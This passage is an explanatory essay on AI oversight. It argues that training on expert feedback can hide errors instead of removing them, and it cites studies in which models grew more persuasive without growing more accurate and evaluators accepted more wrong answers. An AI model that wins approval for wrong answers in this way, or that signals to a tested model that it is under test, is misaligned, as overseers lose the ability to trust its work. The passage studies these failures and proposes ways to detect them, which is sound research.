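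The pessimistic view is that training moves errors to where experts can't see them. Suppose that 10% of a system's replies contain a mistake and experts notice half of these. Training on their feedback removes 90% of the mistakes they notice and none of the others. Experts now find mistakes in 0.5% of replies instead of 5%, which looks like a tenfold improvement. But the true rate has fallen only from 10% to 5.5%, and experts miss more than 90% of the remaining mistakes.

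The system in this example improved, but Wen and colleagues found a worse result, in which their models were no more accurate after training and evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers.

Bowkis and colleagues give more reasons to expect hidden errors in AI systems' work. AI mistakes may not look like human ones, so experienced reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an AI agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. Many copies of the same model can also repeat the same error, which makes separate pieces of work look like independent confirmation. Stronger systems may also be harder to supervise with any method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game, in which debate was the most successful but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

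This argument is about AI systems that do research on the safety of their successors, where a wrong conclusion could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. It applies less strongly to drafting patient messages, where people notice mistakes more often and developers can correct the system. The problem can still occur in any field if reviewers' approval is the only measure of success.

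Developers can test whether training is making a system more persuasive without making it more reliable. They include some tasks whose answers they know but the reviewers don't, and check whether approval of wrong answers rises during training, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The test works for facts and code, but not for questions of value, which have no answer key. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the most accurate judges of their own preferences. That may be true when a patient says which of two replies they like better, but the patient may not know what the preferred reply leaves out.
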